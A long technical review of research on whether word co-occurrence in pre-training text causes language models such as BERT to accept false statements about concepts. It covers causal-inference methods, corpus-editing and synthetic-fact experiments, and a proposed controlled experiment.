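Wrong labels could make the measured false-positive rate rise with overlap score, but probably not steeply. Suppose BERT accepts 50 per cent of the statements that are actually false and 87 per cent of the true ones, whatever their overlap scores. If 2 per cent of the labels are wrong in the lowest-overlap group and 20 per cent in the highest, the measured rates will be about 50.7 and 57.4 per cent, a gap of less than 7 points. Four people checked each statement initially labelled "false", so an error rate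 of 20 per cent in any group seems high.

Peng and colleagues have the annotators' individual votes and could redraw the chart using only statements that all four marked as false. Even a unanimous vote on a generic statement can be debatable, so new annotators who don't know the overlap scores could then label each remaining statement "true in general", "true of some" or "true of none". If the false-positive rate still rose with the overlap score among statements labelled "true of none", wrong labels would be unlikely to explain the increase.

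### A sounder version of the analysis

A logistic regression can examine several of these explanations at once. It uses individual statements instead of groups, and estimates how the probability p that BERT accepts a false statement changes with each of its features:

log [p / (1 − p)] = b₀ + b₁ · overlap + b₂ · similarity + b₃ · length + b₄ · rarity

The co-occurrence hypothesis predicts that b₁ is positive, so that a higher overlap score makes acceptance more likely among statements with the same similarity, length and rarity. Suppose b₁ is 0.4, with overlap measured in standard deviations. An increase of one standard deviation then multiplies the odds of acceptance by about 1.5 (e^0.4), which would raise a 50 per cent chance that BERT accepts a statement to 60 per cent. BERT's general tendency towards "true" mostly affects b₀, the starting level. In the worked example of confounding, b₁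 would be zero.

Four additions would make the result more reliable:

- **True statements.** The regression should include these, with a separate overlap coefficient, to show whether BERT accepts them more often as well when the score is high.
- **A better measure of co-occurrence.** Counts of the concept and the property together in the model's own training text should replace the BM25 scores.
- **Comparison models.** A BERT with reset parameters and one fine-tuned on balanced overlap scores would show how much of b₁ depends on pre-training and how much on the fine-tuning data.
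- **Repeated training.** Three runs are few when their accuracy varies by more than two percentage points. The regression should cover all the runs and report how much b₁ differs between them.

The margin of error should also account for dependence between statements about the same concept. The test set has 178 concepts, with about 12 false statements each. If BERT tends to accept anything about a certain plant, its predictions for that plant's statements will mostly agree, so 12 of them provide less information than 12 predictions about unrelated concepts. The usual formula assumes the statements are independent, which makes the standard error too small. A clustered standard error corrects for this by treating the statements about each concept as a group.

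Clustered standard errors were sometimes more than three times the ordinary ones in work by Miller (2024), cited by *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models. In the example with five groups, the correlation of 0.14 for individual statements is more than six ordinary standard errors from zero. If the true standard error were three times as large, the correlation would be only about two standard errors from zero, just enough to pass the usual test of significance.

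## Estimating the causal effect from corpus counts and existing models

A regression can show that false positives and co-occurrence are still correlated after controlling for similarity, length and rarity. It estimates a causal effect only if it controls for every important confounder. A more direct test is to change the training text and retrain the model, but that is expensive. In *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022) tried to estimate the effect without retraining, using word counts from the corpus and the predictions of existing models.

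Their work concerns facts about named entities, such as which country has Paris as its capital. The models filled in missing words and did not classify statements as true or false.

### Three possible shortcuts

A model completing "Barack Obama was born in ..." could find an answer without using what it has learned about Obama's birth. Elazar and colleagues tested for three such shortcuts:

- **Exact match:** the model repeats the answer from a training sentence with the same wording.
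- **Pattern-object co-occurrence:** it gives the place that most often follows "was born in", whoever the subject is.
- **Subject-object co-occurrence:** it gives the place that most often shares a sentence with "Barack Obama", whatever the prompt asks.

Subject-object co-occurrence is the closest of these to COPEN's hypothesis. In Elazar and colleagues' example, Chicago is the place that appears most often with Obama, so a model using this shortcut answers "Chicago".

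Earlier evidence suggested that the wording of a prompt can affect a model's prediction more than the prompt's subject does. *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?* (2021) compared masked language models' predictions when the subject was visible with their predictions when it was hidden. The two sets of predictions correlated above 0.6 for more than half of the relations.

### The causal graph and the adjustment formula

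A causal graph is a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. In Elazar and colleagues' graph, facts about the world influence how often writers mention a subject and an object together. The facts, these counts and the available wordings produce the sentences in the corpus. The corpus shapes the model, and the model and the prompt produce the prediction. A missing arrow is also an assumption that one thing has no direct influence on another. The researchers chose the arrows by discussion, so the graph reflects their judgment of what matters.

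The graph determines which variables the analysis has to adjust for. The adjustment uses the backdoor formula:

P(Y | do(X)) = Σ_z P(Y | X, Z = z) · P(Z = z)

X is the supposed cause, Y is the outcome and Z is the set of confounders. do(X) means that someone sets X, as in an experiment, instead of just observing it. The formula compares cases that have the same value of Z, then averages the results, weighting each result by how common that value of Z is.

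For subject-object co-occurrence, X is whether an object shares more sentences with the subject than any other object does. Y is whether the model predicts that object. Z is the number of sentences the subject and object share, which the researchers divided into five bands: 0–1, 2–10, 11–100, 101–1,000 and more than 1,000.

The table shows an invented example with only two bands. Each cell gives the number of cases in which the model predicts the object.

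| Shared sentences | Most frequent object | Next most frequent object |
|---|---|---|
| 100 or fewer | 20 of 100 (20%) | 30 of 300 (10%) |
| More than 100 | 200 of 400 (50%) | 60 of 200 (30%) |
| All | 220 of 500 (44%) | 90 of 500 (18%) |

The raw difference is 26 percentage points. Of the 1,000 cases, 40 per cent are in the lower band and 60 per cent in the upper. With these weights, the rate for the most frequent objects is 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 50 = 38 per cent, and the rate for the others is 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 30 = 22 per cent. The adjusted difference, 16 points, is the average treatment effect. The other 10 points arise because the most frequent objects are more often in the upper band, where the model predicts both kinds of object at higher rates.

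### Matching and anti-patterns

Elazar and colleagues compared only objects of the same type. A model completing a sentence about a birthplace is unlikely to answer "math", so comparing "Chicago" with "math" would reveal little about co-occurrence. They also matched each subject's most frequent object with its next most frequent one, keeping the prompt the same. For example, "Safari", the web browser, appears in 269 sentences with "Apple" and 256 with "Google". Completing "Safari is a product of ..." with "Apple" counts as predicting the most frequent object.

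But Apple does make Safari, so the model may have learned the fact. To separate the two explanations, the researchers wrote 194 "anti-patterns" for 35 relations. An anti-pattern takes the same type of answer but expresses a different relation, as in "X is not located in Y" or "X was constructed outside of Y". A model that follows subject-object co-occurrence will still give the original answer. In the paper's examples, a model completed "Paris is not the capital of ..." with "France", which fits the co-occurrence explanation, but completed "Safari was sold to ..." with "Boeing", which does not.

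The other two shortcuts need different comparisons. For pattern-object co-occurrence, the researchers compared the object that appears most often with a given wording to the next most frequent object. For exact match, they compared a wording that appears in the corpus with another wording of the same fact that does not. If a model answers both correctly, there is no sign that it depends on the memorised sentence.

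The facts came from T-REx, a data set that links facts in Wikidata to text in Wikipedia. The researchers counted how often names appeared in the same sentence in English Wikipedia and BookCorpus, a collection of books. This count measures co-occurrence more directly than COPEN's BM25 score does.

They tested 32 masked models: the two main versions of BERT, 25 MultiBERTs (copies of the smaller BERT with different random starting points), four sizes of ALBERT (a BERT variant with fewer parameters) and one RoBERTa. They trained the RoBERTa themselves, on Wikipedia and BookCorpus, because the original's training data is not public.

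### The estimated effects

The table gives the average treatment effects in percentage points, along with the results for three controls.

| Model | Exact match | Pattern-object | Subject-object |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 2.95 | 12.42 | 18.54 |
| BERT-large | 4.14 | 9.27 | 19.81 |
| MultiBERTs (mean of 25) | 3.73 | 9.12 | 17.83 |
| ALBERT (range of four sizes) | 4.24 to 6.32 | 3.10 to 8.15 | 13.95 to 16.52 |
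| Retrained RoBERTa | 5.39 | 16.62 | 5.83 |
| Control: always follows the shortcut | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Control: always answers correctly | 1.62 | 0 | 0.23 |
| Control: random weights (range) | −0.77 to 0.08 | −3.52 to 3.58 | −0.12 to 0.48 |

Subject-object co-occurrence has the largest effect in every model except RoBERTa. The 25 MultiBERTs differ little, with a standard deviation of 0.58 points, so the effect does not depend on a particular set of initial weights. Untrained models with random weights show almost no subject-object effect. Their pattern-object results are noisier, and the smallest ALBERT model's effect of 3.10 is within their range.

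The effects behind these averages vary widely between relations. In the MultiBERTs, the mean subject-object effect is 0.01 points for a person's occupation, 1.93 for place of birth and 1.96 for field of work, but 50.78 for continent, 57.64 for "capital of" and 57.73 for manufacturer. The Obama example is unrepresentative because it comes from a relation with hardly any effect. A relation can also have a large effect for one shortcut and almost none for another. For "capital of", the pattern-object effect is only 0.41.

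Elazar and colleagues suggest that some effects may be small because the models did not retain the facts, used other shortcuts or learned to generalise. Another possibility is that co-occurrence is a more useful shortcut for some relations than for others. For example, the country that appears most often with a capital city is usually the right answer.

### What an effect of 18.54 points means

After the adjustment for shared sentences, BERT-base predicts an object an estimated 18.54 percentage points more often when the object ranks first in co-occurrence with the subject than when it ranks second. The estimate gives only the difference between the two rates, which could be 20 and 1.46 per cent, or 60 and 41.46 per cent.

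Elazar and colleagues make the stronger claim that 18.54 per cent of BERT-base's predictions will be based on the most frequent object. A difference between two average rates cannot establish how the model arrived at any particular prediction. König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026) make the same point about this type of study in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*. Such studies average over many cases within a single training run, so they cannot measure the effect for an individual case. The estimate also does not measure the effect of one more shared sentence, or the share of BERT's errors that comes from co-occurrence.

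It is also unclear how many of the predictions behind the 18.54 points were errors. The paper defines a prediction as following the shortcut whenever it is the most frequent object, even if that object is the right answer. A model that always answered correctly should then have a sizeable effect, because the right answer is often the most frequent object, yet this control scored only 0.23. In one of the paper's examples, a model completes "Paris, the capital of ..." with "France", the object that occurs most often with "Paris", but the paper marks the shortcut as unused. The analysis may have treated correct answers differently from the written definition. If it excluded them, the estimate is closer to a measure of error and more relevant to COPEN's false positives.

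### Confounders missing from the graph

The backdoor formula gives a causal effect only if Z contains all the confounders that need adjustment. Elazar and colleagues call this assumption strong and untestable. Z may omit, for example, how common the object is in the whole corpus. "France" appears in many articles, which makes it more likely to be the country that co-occurs most often with a given city and may also make it an easier answer for the model. Matching "France" with a less common country does not remove this difference.

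Experiments suggest that the frequency of a name can by itself affect a model's answers. Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, trained models with 163 million parameters to answer questions such as which of two countries is larger. Early in training, the models tended to choose whichever country they had seen more often. The tendency was much weaker when the researchers selected natural text that mentioned each country about equally often. The tendency also faded with further training, but the models remained more accurate when the right answer was the more common country. Chan and colleagues saw a similar early preference in OLMo-2 models with up to 32 billion parameters, though they did not alter those models' training data. All these models predict text from left to right, so the effect could differ in size in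 BERT.

An object's frequency and its co-occurrence with a subject are hard to separate in existing data. *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (2026) measured how well a simple linear formula could reproduce the way OLMo 3 7B gets from a subject to an object. The formula's accuracy had a correlation of 0.57 with the object's frequency and 0.46 with the frequency of the subject-object pair. Leaving out object frequency may make the estimated effect of co-occurrence too large, but this isn't certain, because *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (2025) found that models readily recognise facts with a common subject and a rare object but struggle with the same facts in reverse.

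A sensitivity analysis calculates how strong a missing confounder would have to be to explain the result. Elazar and colleagues left this to future work, but a simple version needs only one multiplication:

bias = (confounder's effect on the prediction) × (difference in how common it is between the two groups)

Suppose being a common name makes an object 40 percentage points more likely to be the model's answer. To account for the whole 18.54 points, the proportion of common names would have to be about 46 points higher among the most frequent objects than among the next most frequent (18.54 / 0.40). A gap of 15 points would explain RoBERTa's 5.83. Researchers could find the real gap by counting the common names in the corpus.

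The method depends on other assumptions too:

- **Both kinds of case in every band.** If nearly all objects with more than 1,000 shared sentences are a subject's most frequent companion, there will be few others in that band to compare them with. König and colleagues note that this requirement becomes harder to meet when an analysis adjusts for confounders.
- **No interference between cases.** All the facts share one set of model parameters, so sentences about Lyon and France may change the model's answer about Paris. König and colleagues say that researchers have paid little attention to this problem.
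- **One version of the treatment.** *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) warns that an effect is poorly defined if the treatment comes in hidden versions with different outcomes. A sentence containing "Paris" and "France" may state that Paris is the capital or report a football match. The count treats them alike, but they may teach the model different things.

The last assumption matters most for COPEN's hypothesis, because an effect of all shared sentences does not show that accidental pairings have any effect.

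### Why RoBERTa differs

The retrained RoBERTa learned from the same kinds of text as BERT, but its subject-object effect is less than a third as large. Corpus counts evidently do not determine how much a model relies on them. Elazar and colleagues suggest that an extra training task may explain the difference. RoBERTa learned only to restore hidden words, while BERT also learned to predict whether one passage follows another, and ALBERT also learned to put passages in order. Elazar and colleagues did not test this by training a BERT without the extra task, and the models differ in other ways, including how they split words into tokens.

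Training length is a less likely reason. The researchers saved the RoBERTa model after each of 83 passes through the corpus, and its subject-object effect had levelled off after about 20. Its exact-match effect began to rise only after about 30 passes, which is consistent with repetition leading a model to memorise particular sentences.

In Li and colleagues' experiments with hidden clue words, however, the released RoBERTa depended slightly more on co-occurring words than BERT did. The two studies used different versions of RoBERTa and measured different things. Until someone explains why their results differ, applying BERT's 18.54 points to another model is unsafe.

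### Later causal estimates

Some questions about training allow a more convincing comparison without retraining. *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2025) studies the effect of giving a piece of text its own token. The usual methods rank possible tokens and add them to the vocabulary until it reaches a fixed size. Pieces ranked just above and below the cutoff should be very similar, so a sudden difference in how well the model predicts them is probably an effect of having a token. In a model with 57 million parameters, having a token made the same characters about 17 times as probable. The method mainly assumes that nothing else changes abruptly at the cutoff, which is easier to defend than assuming that a list of confounders is complete. Co-occurrence counts have no comparable cutoff, so researchers cannot simply use the same method for monuments and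 decoration.

Researchers could check Elazar and colleagues' approach using artificial text. *Causally Evaluating the Learnability of Formal Language Tasks* (2026) generated text from simple artificial languages. It compared models trained on text that happened to have a certain property with models trained on text that the researchers had forced to have it. A similar study could use the backdoor formula to estimate the effect of co-occurrence, then change the co-occurrence in the artificial text and see whether the estimate was right.

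Other recent work changes the data directly, and its results suggest that co-occurrence is only part of the explanation. *Rewriting History* (Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues, 2025) removed documents that paired a fact's subject and object from part of OLMo 2's training. The models learned fewer of the facts but still did much better than a baseline that always gave the most common answer. *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?* (2026) changed how often verb constructions appeared in GPT-2's fine-tuning data, and found that tripling the usual construction had a larger effect than tripling the unusual one.

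### A version for statements about concepts

The published estimates are about entities and word prediction, and do not measure how co-occurrence affects a fine-tuned model's verdicts on concepts. Because the effect varies so much between relations, 18 points would be a poor guess for "Monuments are used for decoration". But researchers could adapt the design to COPEN:

| Part of the design | Facts about entities | Statements about concepts |
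|---|---|---|
| Subject | Safari | Monuments |
| Treatment | "Apple" shares the most sentences with "Safari" | "Decoration" shares the most sentences with "monuments" among the uses that annotators reject |
| Matched control | "Google", the next most frequent company | The next most frequent rejected use, perhaps "advertising" |
| Anti-pattern | "Safari was sold to ..." | "Monuments prevent decoration" |
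| Outcome | The model predicts the company | The fine-tuned model answers "true" |

Both uses must be false of monuments in general. If the treatment were "remembrance", a model that accepted the statement would be right, and the comparison would mix knowledge with error. The researchers could collect possible uses from ConceptNet and ask annotators which ones are false of monuments.

They would also have to match the two uses on how common they are in the corpus and on how plausible they sound. Annotators who have not seen the counts could rate the plausibility of each use. With these ratings and the word frequencies as Z, the estimate would be

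effect = Σ_z [P("true" | treatment, z) − P("true" | control, z)] · P(z)

The anti-pattern needs more care here than in word prediction. If "Monuments are used for decoration" is false, "Monuments are not used for decoration" is true, and a model should accept it. "Monuments prevent decoration" is a better choice because it is false and keeps the two important words. If BERT accepts it more often than "Monuments prevent advertising", the association between the words probably affects BERT's answers regardless of the relation. If co-occurrence makes a difference only with "used for", BERT's answers must depend partly on the statement's meaning.

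The negated statement is still useful as a second test. People may disagree about whether monuments are for decoration, but a model cannot be right to accept both the statement and its denial. BERT may accept both because it handles "not" badly, so the researchers should check whether it does so more often for "decoration" than for "advertising".

Researchers could also keep the property and change the concept, as COPEN does. Using similarity measures like those of Misra and colleagues, they could choose two concepts that lack the property and are equally similar to a concept that has it, but that appear with the property at different rates. The frequency of the property would then be the same in both statements, but researchers would still have to match the frequencies of the concepts.

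A study with a few hundred pairs could detect a moderate effect. If BERT accepted only the treatment statement in 60 of 300 pairs and only the control in 30, the estimated effect would be 10 percentage points, with a 95 per cent margin of error of about 6 points if the pairs were independent. A study of that size could easily miss an effect as small as RoBERTa's 5.83 points.

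## Changing the training text to see whether the errors follow

The backdoor formula adjusts only for confounders that a researcher has thought of and can measure. Changing the training text avoids this problem. Suppose a researcher trains two copies of BERT from the same starting weights, on two corpora that differ only in how often they pair "monuments" with "decoration". The researcher then tests both copies on the statement "Monuments are used for decoration". Its length and plausibility are the same for both, so if the copy trained on more pairings accepts it more often, the cause is either the pairings or chance.

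Differences between models trained on different text could be due to chance. Nadkarni and colleagues repeated short stretches of OLMo 2's pre-training from the same starting point, with the same text in the same order, and still got different results, which they attributed to noise from distributing the work across many processors. A convincing test therefore needs several models for each corpus. Pre-training even one large model is expensive, so researchers fine-tune an existing model, retrain one over a short stretch of text, or train a small model from scratch.

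### Invented capitals and famous animals

Zhang, Li and Wu (2024), in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, fine-tuned existing models on invented facts, which could not have appeared in the pre-training text. They made up 20 countries, gave each a capital, and gave each capital an animal it is famous for. For example, the capital of Andoria is Copperton, which is famous for its lion.

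The facts appear in two kinds of text. The plain text states each fact in ten wordings, such as "Copperton is the capital of Andoria". The indirect text leaves the reader to work the fact out. One passage gives each of four cities a colour, with green for Copperton, and then states that the capital of Andoria is green. The other three cities are random distractors, included so that "Copperton" is not the only city that occurs with "Andoria". The remaining indirect passages are multiple-choice questions followed by the letter of the right answer.

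Zhang and colleagues used two ratios to find out what the models had learned:

comparison ratio = p("Copperton" | "The capital city of Andoria is") / p("Brightwater" | "The capital city of Andoria is")

negation ratio = p("Copperton" | "The capital city of Andoria is") / p("Copperton" | "The capital city of Andoria is not")

Suppose a model gives "Copperton" a probability of 0.60 after "is" and gives "Brightwater" 0.01. The comparison ratio is 60, so the model links Copperton with Andoria. If "Copperton" still has a probability of 0.58 after "is not", the negation ratio is 1.03. A model that predicts "Copperton" just because "capital" and "Andoria" are present will predict it in both sentences. A model that has learned the fact might lower the probability to 0.03 after "is not", for a ratio of 20.

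After training on the plain text, the models had high comparison ratios but negation ratios close to 1, while after training on the indirect text, both ratios were well above 1. A negation ratio near 1 can also come from a poor grasp of negation, as BERT's trouble with "not" shows, but the same pre-trained models did respond to "not" after training on the indirect text. Rote learning is a more likely alternative explanation, because the plain text repeats each fact without ever using "not", and a model that has memorised those sentences may continue them the same way whatever comes just before the city's name.

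The models also answered questions about the facts. These are the accuracies for LLaMA 3 8B, a model from Meta with 8 billion parameters.

| Task | Example | Plain text | Indirect text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | Which animal is Copperton famous for? | 100% | 100% |
| Multiple choice | The same, with four options | 58.2% | 98.8% |
| Reversed question | Which city is famous for its lion? | 52.5% | 97.5% |
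| Comparison | Which of two cities' famous animals runs faster? | 65.0% | 84.0% |
| Two-step question | Which animal is the capital of Andoria famous for? | 38.8% | 92.5% |

A model can answer the direct question by producing the word associated with "Copperton" and "famous", but the other questions require it to use the fact in a new way. The gap on two-step questions was about as large for the larger 70-billion-parameter LLaMA 3 (35.0 against 91.2 per cent).

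The multiple-choice result is the weakest of the five. Zhang and colleagues warn in an appendix that a model trained on their multiple-choice passages will score close to 100 per cent on that task, which makes the score meaningless. They also chose the training settings that gave the best multiple-choice score.

Another weakness is that the indirect text may not remove the co-occurrence. The distractors change from passage to passage. If they come from the other 19 capitals, each appears with Andoria in about one passage in six, while Copperton appears in all of them. Keeping the same three distractors for each country would have made all four cities co-occur with it equally often. The indirect passages also give the model practice in combining information, which could help with two-step questions regardless of co-occurrence. Still, indirect text also had an advantage with real facts recently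 added to Wikipedia. LLaMA 3 8B correctly answered 61.3 per cent of multi-step questions after training on plain statements and 74.6 per cent after training on indirect ones.

### Resetting layers and "active forgetting"

A model like LLaMA processes text through a sequence of layers, each with its own parameters. To find where fine-tuning had stored the new facts, Zhang and colleagues restored the layers to their pre-trained values one after another and retested the model each time. After training on the plain text, answers to direct questions depended mainly on changes in the middle layers, while answers to multiple-choice questions depended on changes in the lowest third. After training on the indirect text, both kinds of answers depended on changes in the lowest third. The researchers conclude that the middle layers hold co-occurrence statistics and the lowest third holds usable facts.

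They used this finding to design a remedy called active forgetting. Once a model has learned to predict the plain text as well as it can, nothing in its training pushes it to learn the facts in a more useful form. The remedy resets the upper two thirds of the layers, which makes the predictions worse, and then trains the whole model on the same text a second time. For LLaMA 3 8B, accuracy rose from 38.8 to 51.2 per cent on two-step questions and from 58.2 to 71.3 per cent on multiple choice. The gains were smaller on questions about real facts, where accuracy rose from 61.3 to 66.2 per cent on the recent Wikipedia facts and from 30.9 to 33.0 per cent on a set of questions about Wikipedia articles.

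The remedy recovered less than a quarter of the difference between the plain and indirect texts on two-step questions. Training only the lowest third of the layers did not help either (40.5 per cent). Zhang and colleagues suggest that the lower layers learn the co-occurrence when no other layers can change. If so, the models usually store co-occurrence in the middle layers but can store it elsewhere.

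These experiments test COPEN's claim only indirectly. The models are generative, the facts concern named places rather than concepts, and the new text was added in fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues expect learning to be harder in pre-training, when a model has no existing knowledge to build on. The experiments show that a model can learn which words go together without learning a fact it can use. A more basic difference is that their plain text contains the facts it is meant to teach, while the temple passage contains no statement about what monuments are for.

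### Removing and editing pre-training documents

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, a collection of web text. They then chose a set of quiz questions and deleted every document that mentioned both the subject of a question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence. This removed about 30 per cent of C4. A second model, trained on the remaining text, did much worse than the first on questions that had originally had many matching documents. Both models did badly on questions that had originally had few.

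The second model also trained for 30 per cent fewer steps, which made it slightly worse in general. Kandpal and colleagues therefore compared the models only on questions whose documents they had removed, but that does not separate the effect of the missing documents from the effect of shorter training. Removing a random 30 per cent of the documents would have been a fairer comparison. The deletion also removed statements of fact, not just accidental pairings. Of 300 matching documents the researchers read, 33 per cent contained enough information to answer the question and another 27 per cent had something relevant.

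Nadkarni and colleagues made smaller changes and controlled them better. They retrained OLMo 2 over only 150 or 500 steps, and the documents they swapped in were nearly always exactly as long as the ones they removed. Accuracy on the affected facts fell but stayed 31 to 67 percentage points above the most-common-answer baseline, and accuracy on other facts hardly changed. Learning stopped completely only when they replaced every document that mentioned either the subject or the object, which was 17 to 44 per cent of the text.

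They also used BM25, COPEN's search formula, to choose which documents to replace. For each question in three exam-style question sets, they searched for the question together with its right answer and replaced the 1,000 best matches. Accuracy fell by 13 to 42 points, depending on the model and the question set. Documents with high BM25 scores evidently affect what a model learns. But because the searches included the right answer, they would have found many documents that explain it. The results do not show what happens when a high-scoring document merely contains the words of a false statement.

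One of their experiments comes closer to COPEN's question. OLMo 2 tended to misread sentences about, for example, a developer and a designer when the pronoun did not fit the profession's stereotype. Nadkarni and colleagues took documents that mentioned such a profession and changed every stereotypical pronoun from "he" to "she" or the reverse, whether or not it referred to the person with that job. After retraining, the gap between stereotypical and other sentences shrank in both sizes of model. This is some evidence that co-occurrence alone can cause errors about concepts, since professions are concepts and many of the changed pronouns did not refer to the professional. But other pronouns did, so some of the edited text stated, for example, that a particular developer was a woman.

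### Setting frequencies by hand

Masked models are small enough to train from scratch many times. Wei, Garrette and colleagues (2021) trained BERT this way to study grammar in *Frequency Effects on Syntactic Rule Learning in Transformers*. They removed every Wikipedia sentence containing any of 60 chosen verbs, then put some back so that each verb form appeared a set number of times. In one experiment, they kept one form of each verb at 100 or 1,000 appearances and varied the other from 1 to 10,000. They then tested whether BERT chose the verb form, such as "add" or "adds", that agreed with the subject of a sentence.

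BERT made more errors when the wrong form was the more common one. A classifier could still tell from BERT's internal vectors whether a verb was singular or plural, and its success did not depend on which form was more common. BERT therefore seems to have encoded the information it needed but still predicted the more common form. A model that accepts a false statement about monuments could be making the same kind of mistake.

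However, Wei and colleagues changed how often single words appeared, not how often two words appeared together. Their results also count against an explanation based on co-occurrence alone, because BERT rarely chose the wrong verb form even for unfamiliar pairs. On sentences from Wikipedia, its error rate was 3.3 per cent when the subject and verb had shared a training sentence and only 8.8 per cent when they never had.

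*When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* varies an association between words in synthetic training text. The researchers invented 20,000 people and trained models similar to GPT-2 on biographies of half of them. With probability ρ, a person's surname determined details such as birthplace; otherwise the details were random. As ρ rose from 0 to 1, the models recalled fewer details correctly, even though the training text included 50 versions of each biography. They also became less likely to answer "I don't know" about people who were not in the training text. Increasing the models' size from 100 million to 1 billion parameters did not help. This is good evidence that a stronger association can cause more errors, but the surname was often a reliable clue here, unlike the word "Monuments" in the temple passage.

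A falsehood's consistency may matter as much as its frequency. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) trained small models on equal amounts of correct and incorrect text. When all the errors followed one rule, the smallest model preferred the correct completion in 47 per cent of pairs. When the errors followed ten different rules, it did so in 90 per cent. The share of probability on correct completions did not rise, so the increase came from wrong answers competing with one another, not from the model becoming better at recognising the truth. If accidental pairings work the same way, a hundred passages that pair monuments with decoration should mislead a model more than a hundred that pair monuments with many different things.

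### General statements in BERT's training text

In *Does Pre-training Induce Systematic Inference?*, Porada, Sordoni and Cheung (2021) pre-trained a BERT model, which is a masked model, on Wikipedia and books and saved 20 versions along the way. They then inserted general statements about concepts, such as "A bird can fly", into each version's next batch of training text, updated the model once, and measured how its other predictions changed.

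If BERT reasons from birds to robins, the update should raise the probability of "fly" in "A robin can ..." by more than that of a control word. By the end of pre-training, it raised both equally. It also raised the probability BERT gave to robins being fish by more than the probability it gave to robins being birds. Porada and colleagues conclude that BERT picks up common-sense knowledge from co-occurrence patterns, but they infer this from ruling out one form of reasoning and did not vary co-occurrence. After fine-tuning on labelled examples, the same BERT judged statements like these with 89 per cent accuracy, so its behaviour before fine-tuning is a poor guide to its judgements afterwards.

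Artificial text gives a researcher full control, but a model may learn things from it that it would not learn from natural text. Kassner, Krojer and Schütze (2020), in *Are Pretrained Language Models Symbolic Reasoners Over Knowledge?*, trained BERT on invented facts, half of them involving symmetrical relations such as "is married to". BERT treated nearly all relations as symmetrical, including those that were not. In another experiment, a single-layer BERT learned exceptions to a general pattern less easily than facts that fitted it. COPEN's statements about concepts include many exceptions, so a test of its claim should use mostly natural text.

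### Suppressing frequent falsehoods

Another approach leaves the corpus unchanged and trains the model not to give popular wrong answers. Liu, Lv and colleagues (2026) argue in *PretrainRL* that editing the corpus would introduce new biases. In their example, the statement that Brand A shoes are red appears in a corpus 1,000 times as often as the statement that Brand B shoes are blue. A model may then learn to complete "shoes are" with "red" and ignore the brand. This resembles the pattern-object shortcut that Elazar and colleagues studied.

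To find these answers, Liu and colleagues had each model generate many answers to factual questions and collected the 20 most common answers to each type of question. For every training question, they drew five wrong answers from this list and paired each with the right one. They then combined direct preference optimisation, which makes the right answer more probable relative to the wrong one, with ordinary next-word training, which raises the right answer's absolute probability. The table shows accuracy on PopQA, a set of questions about mostly obscure facts.

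| Model | Before | Next-word training only | Preference training only | Both (PretrainRL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 13.05% | 29.97% | 9.67% | 37.69% |
| Qwen3-8B | 16.32% | 38.53% | 13.08% | 48.61% |
| Llama 3 8B | 23.66% | 13.40% | 15.68% | 50.16% |

Qwen3-14B improved from 19.41 to 63.44 per cent. For the two smaller Qwen models, adding the wrong answers to training gave scores 8 to 10 points higher than next-word training alone. As a side effect, Qwen3-4B's score on a set of hard reasoning tasks fell from 71.80 to 66.07, though its scores on other general tests changed less.

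Despite the method's name, Liu and colleagues applied it to models that had already finished their main pre-training. They also seem to have trained and tested on the same PopQA questions, so the gains measure how well the models memorised those answers. They identified the falsehoods from the models' output, not from counts in a corpus. The method could suppress a wrong answer whatever its cause, so its success is not evidence that co-occurrence caused the errors.

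### An experiment that would test the claim about concepts

None of these studies adds passages that mention a concept and a property together without saying that the concept has the property, then tests whether a masked model accepts the false statement that it does. Such an experiment is feasible, but it should train the models from scratch. *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?* fine-tuned GPT-2 instead, and acknowledges that it could not rule out effects of an imbalance already in the model's pre-training text.

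The experiment would use sets of two concepts and two properties in which every pairing is false, such as lizards and beetles with producing milk and having feathers. Annotators would confirm that no member of either concept has either property, to avoid ambiguous statements like "Monuments are used for decoration". The researchers would delete every Wikipedia passage that pairs these concepts with these properties, then add new passages to make four corpora.

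| Corpus | What the added passages contain | Example | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pairing | Lizards with milk, beetles with feathers, nothing asserted | "The keeper fed the lizards and went out to buy milk." | 10 |
| Swapped pairing | Lizards with feathers, beetles with milk, nothing asserted | "The keeper fed the lizards and went out to buy feathers." | 10 |
| Assertion | The first pairing, stated as fact | "Lizards produce milk." | 5 |
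| Denial | The first pairing, denied | "Lizards do not produce milk." | 5 |

The first two corpora contain the same words equally often and differ only in which words occur together. The words of each false statement occur together in one corpus and apart in the other, so the statement's length, plausibility and rare words cannot explain a difference in whether models accept it. Each model in the first group would have a counterpart in the second with the same starting weights and document order.

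The 150 sets would provide 600 false statements. A third of the sets would get 10 passages per pairing, a third 100 and a third 1,000, to show whether the effect grows with exposure. This range makes sense because Wei and colleagues' BERT models needed 10 to 100 examples of a verb form to learn whether it was singular or plural. This would add about 111,000 short passages to the training text, or slightly more than 0.1 per cent of Wikipedia. A language model could write them, and annotators could check a sample for passages that hint at the property.

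The researchers should then fine-tune every model in the same way, three times on each of two sets of statements: COPEN's own training statements and a set balanced for overlap score. This would check whether any effect depends on a cue learned in fine-tuning.

The main outcome would be

effect = P("true" | words paired) − P("true" | words kept apart)

averaged over the statements and the pairs of models. A general leaning towards "true" cancels out of this difference. If the effect at 1,000 passages varied between pairs of models with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, ten pairs would give a 95 per cent margin of error of about 3 points. The analysis should also allow for variation between the sets of concepts.

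Before fine-tuning, the researchers would check whether the pairings had left an association by testing whether "lizards" makes a hidden "milk" more probable. They should do this at several points in pre-training, because an association that appears early may be gone by the end. *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models* (2025) found that models first rely on co-occurrence when they learn to connect words with a described scene, but that their later improvement no longer follows co-occurrence.

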